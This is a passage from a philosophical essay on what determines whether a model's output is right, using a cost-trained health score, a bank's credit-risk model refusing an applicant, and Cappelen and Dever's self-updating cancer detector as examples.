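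This principle favours reading the health score as a measure of cost. Staff who take a high score to mean that a patient will be expensive learn something reliable about Black and White patients alike, whereas staff who take it as a measure of illness will be misled about who is sickest. The principle seems right about what people can learn from the score, but it would also let a supplier answer every complaint about an inaccurate product by finding something else that the product measures accurately.

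The training labels, the designers' purpose, the users' practice and an institution's formal decision could each give Lucie's result a different meaning.

| What fixes the standard | What "high risk" means for Lucie | When the output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels | A human assessor would have rated her high risk | The assessor would have given her a good rating |
| Designers' purpose | She is likely to default | Her chance of defaulting is low |
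| Users' practice | The bank has good reason to refuse her | The bank would do well to lend to her |
| Institution's decision | She meets a written definition, such as a 10 per cent chance of missing three payments in a row | Her chance is below 10 per cent |

Lucie may never find out whether the output was right by any of these standards. Because the bank refused her, nobody will see whether she would have repaid. The bank has repayment records only for the people it accepted, so the evidence underdetermines whether it misjudged those it refused. The bank could reduce this underdetermination by lending to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, which might be expensive but would show how often such people default.

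### Telling the explanations apart

Two people may score the same output differently because its meaning is indeterminate, because its meaning is clear but they disagree about whether to use it, or because they are choosing a standard where none had been chosen before. The disagreement alone is weak evidence for any of these explanations.

If the health score's training labels determine what it means, it predicted cost accurately and hospitals misused the predictions. It predicted need inaccurately if its meaning depends instead on its stated goal. Both views give the score a determinate meaning, but they differ on who made the mistake. A hospital can reasonably blame the supplier if it was promised a measure of need, but only itself if it bought a forecast of spending and used it to choose patients. Contracts, instructions and records of how staff used the score would help to decide between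 these descriptions.

The case for indeterminacy would be stronger if all of those facts were known and still favoured neither standard. For example, a developer might train a score on costs without stating a purpose, and hospitals might use it about equally for planning budgets and for choosing patients. An investigator could then know everything about the score's history and use and still have no reason to call the disputed flags right or wrong. In the invented hospital, 35 of the 100 flags would have no definite verdict, while the other 65 would still be clearly right or wrong. The same may be true of language models, whose stages of training reward predicting text, winning approval and stating truths to different degrees.

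Institutions can avoid some of these disputes by declaring a standard before they score anything. A useful declaration would state what the output is about, how to measure it, which cases to exclude and who decides doubtful cases. A hospital might define "high need" as having at least four active chronic conditions, as found in an examination offered to every patient. The examination matters because a count from existing records would miss undiagnosed conditions.

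Declaring a new standard does not change a model's weights. If a hospital declares that a score trained on cost should measure need, the score will still predict cost, and the hospital will have to count more of the outputs as errors. To get different outputs, the developers would have to retrain the model on different labels or replace it.

One way to tell whether a declaration settles an open choice or describes an existing standard is to ask whether it could be mistaken. If a mathematician declared that the Lean statement allowing zeros was Fermat's Last Theorem, other mathematicians would correct her, because the theorem already had a meaning that excluded zeros. If a bank declares that "default" means three missed payments in a row instead of four, the definition may be inconvenient, but the bank has not made a mistake. Hospitals seem to fall in between, because they can choose whether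 to require four conditions or five, but would be mistaken to define need as past spending.

Cappelen and Dever describe a case in which even the experts might not know whether they were correcting a mistake or making a choice. A cancer detector keeps learning after its training and begins to disagree with its labels. It may have become better than the labellers at finding cancer, it may have found a medically more useful category that includes some cancers and leaves out others, or it may be tracking a collection of blood chemistry readings that interests nobody. Doctors could tell whether the detector was useless by following patients to see who became ill and which treatments worked. But if it had found the more useful category, they would still have to decide whether to keep using the word "cancer" for it. Cappelen and Dever think it plausible that many such questions have no answer until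 speakers decide, perhaps over the course of a century.

A later decision of this kind can settle how doctors should read the detector from then on, but it is much less clear that it can settle what last year's outputs meant. The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale whenever a declared standard has to be applied to a case nobody foresaw. Suppose the bank has defined default as three missed payments in a row, and a borrower misses three during a payment holiday the bank granted. The bank can amend its definition, but it will be deciding whether the network was right about that borrower after the network has produced its output.
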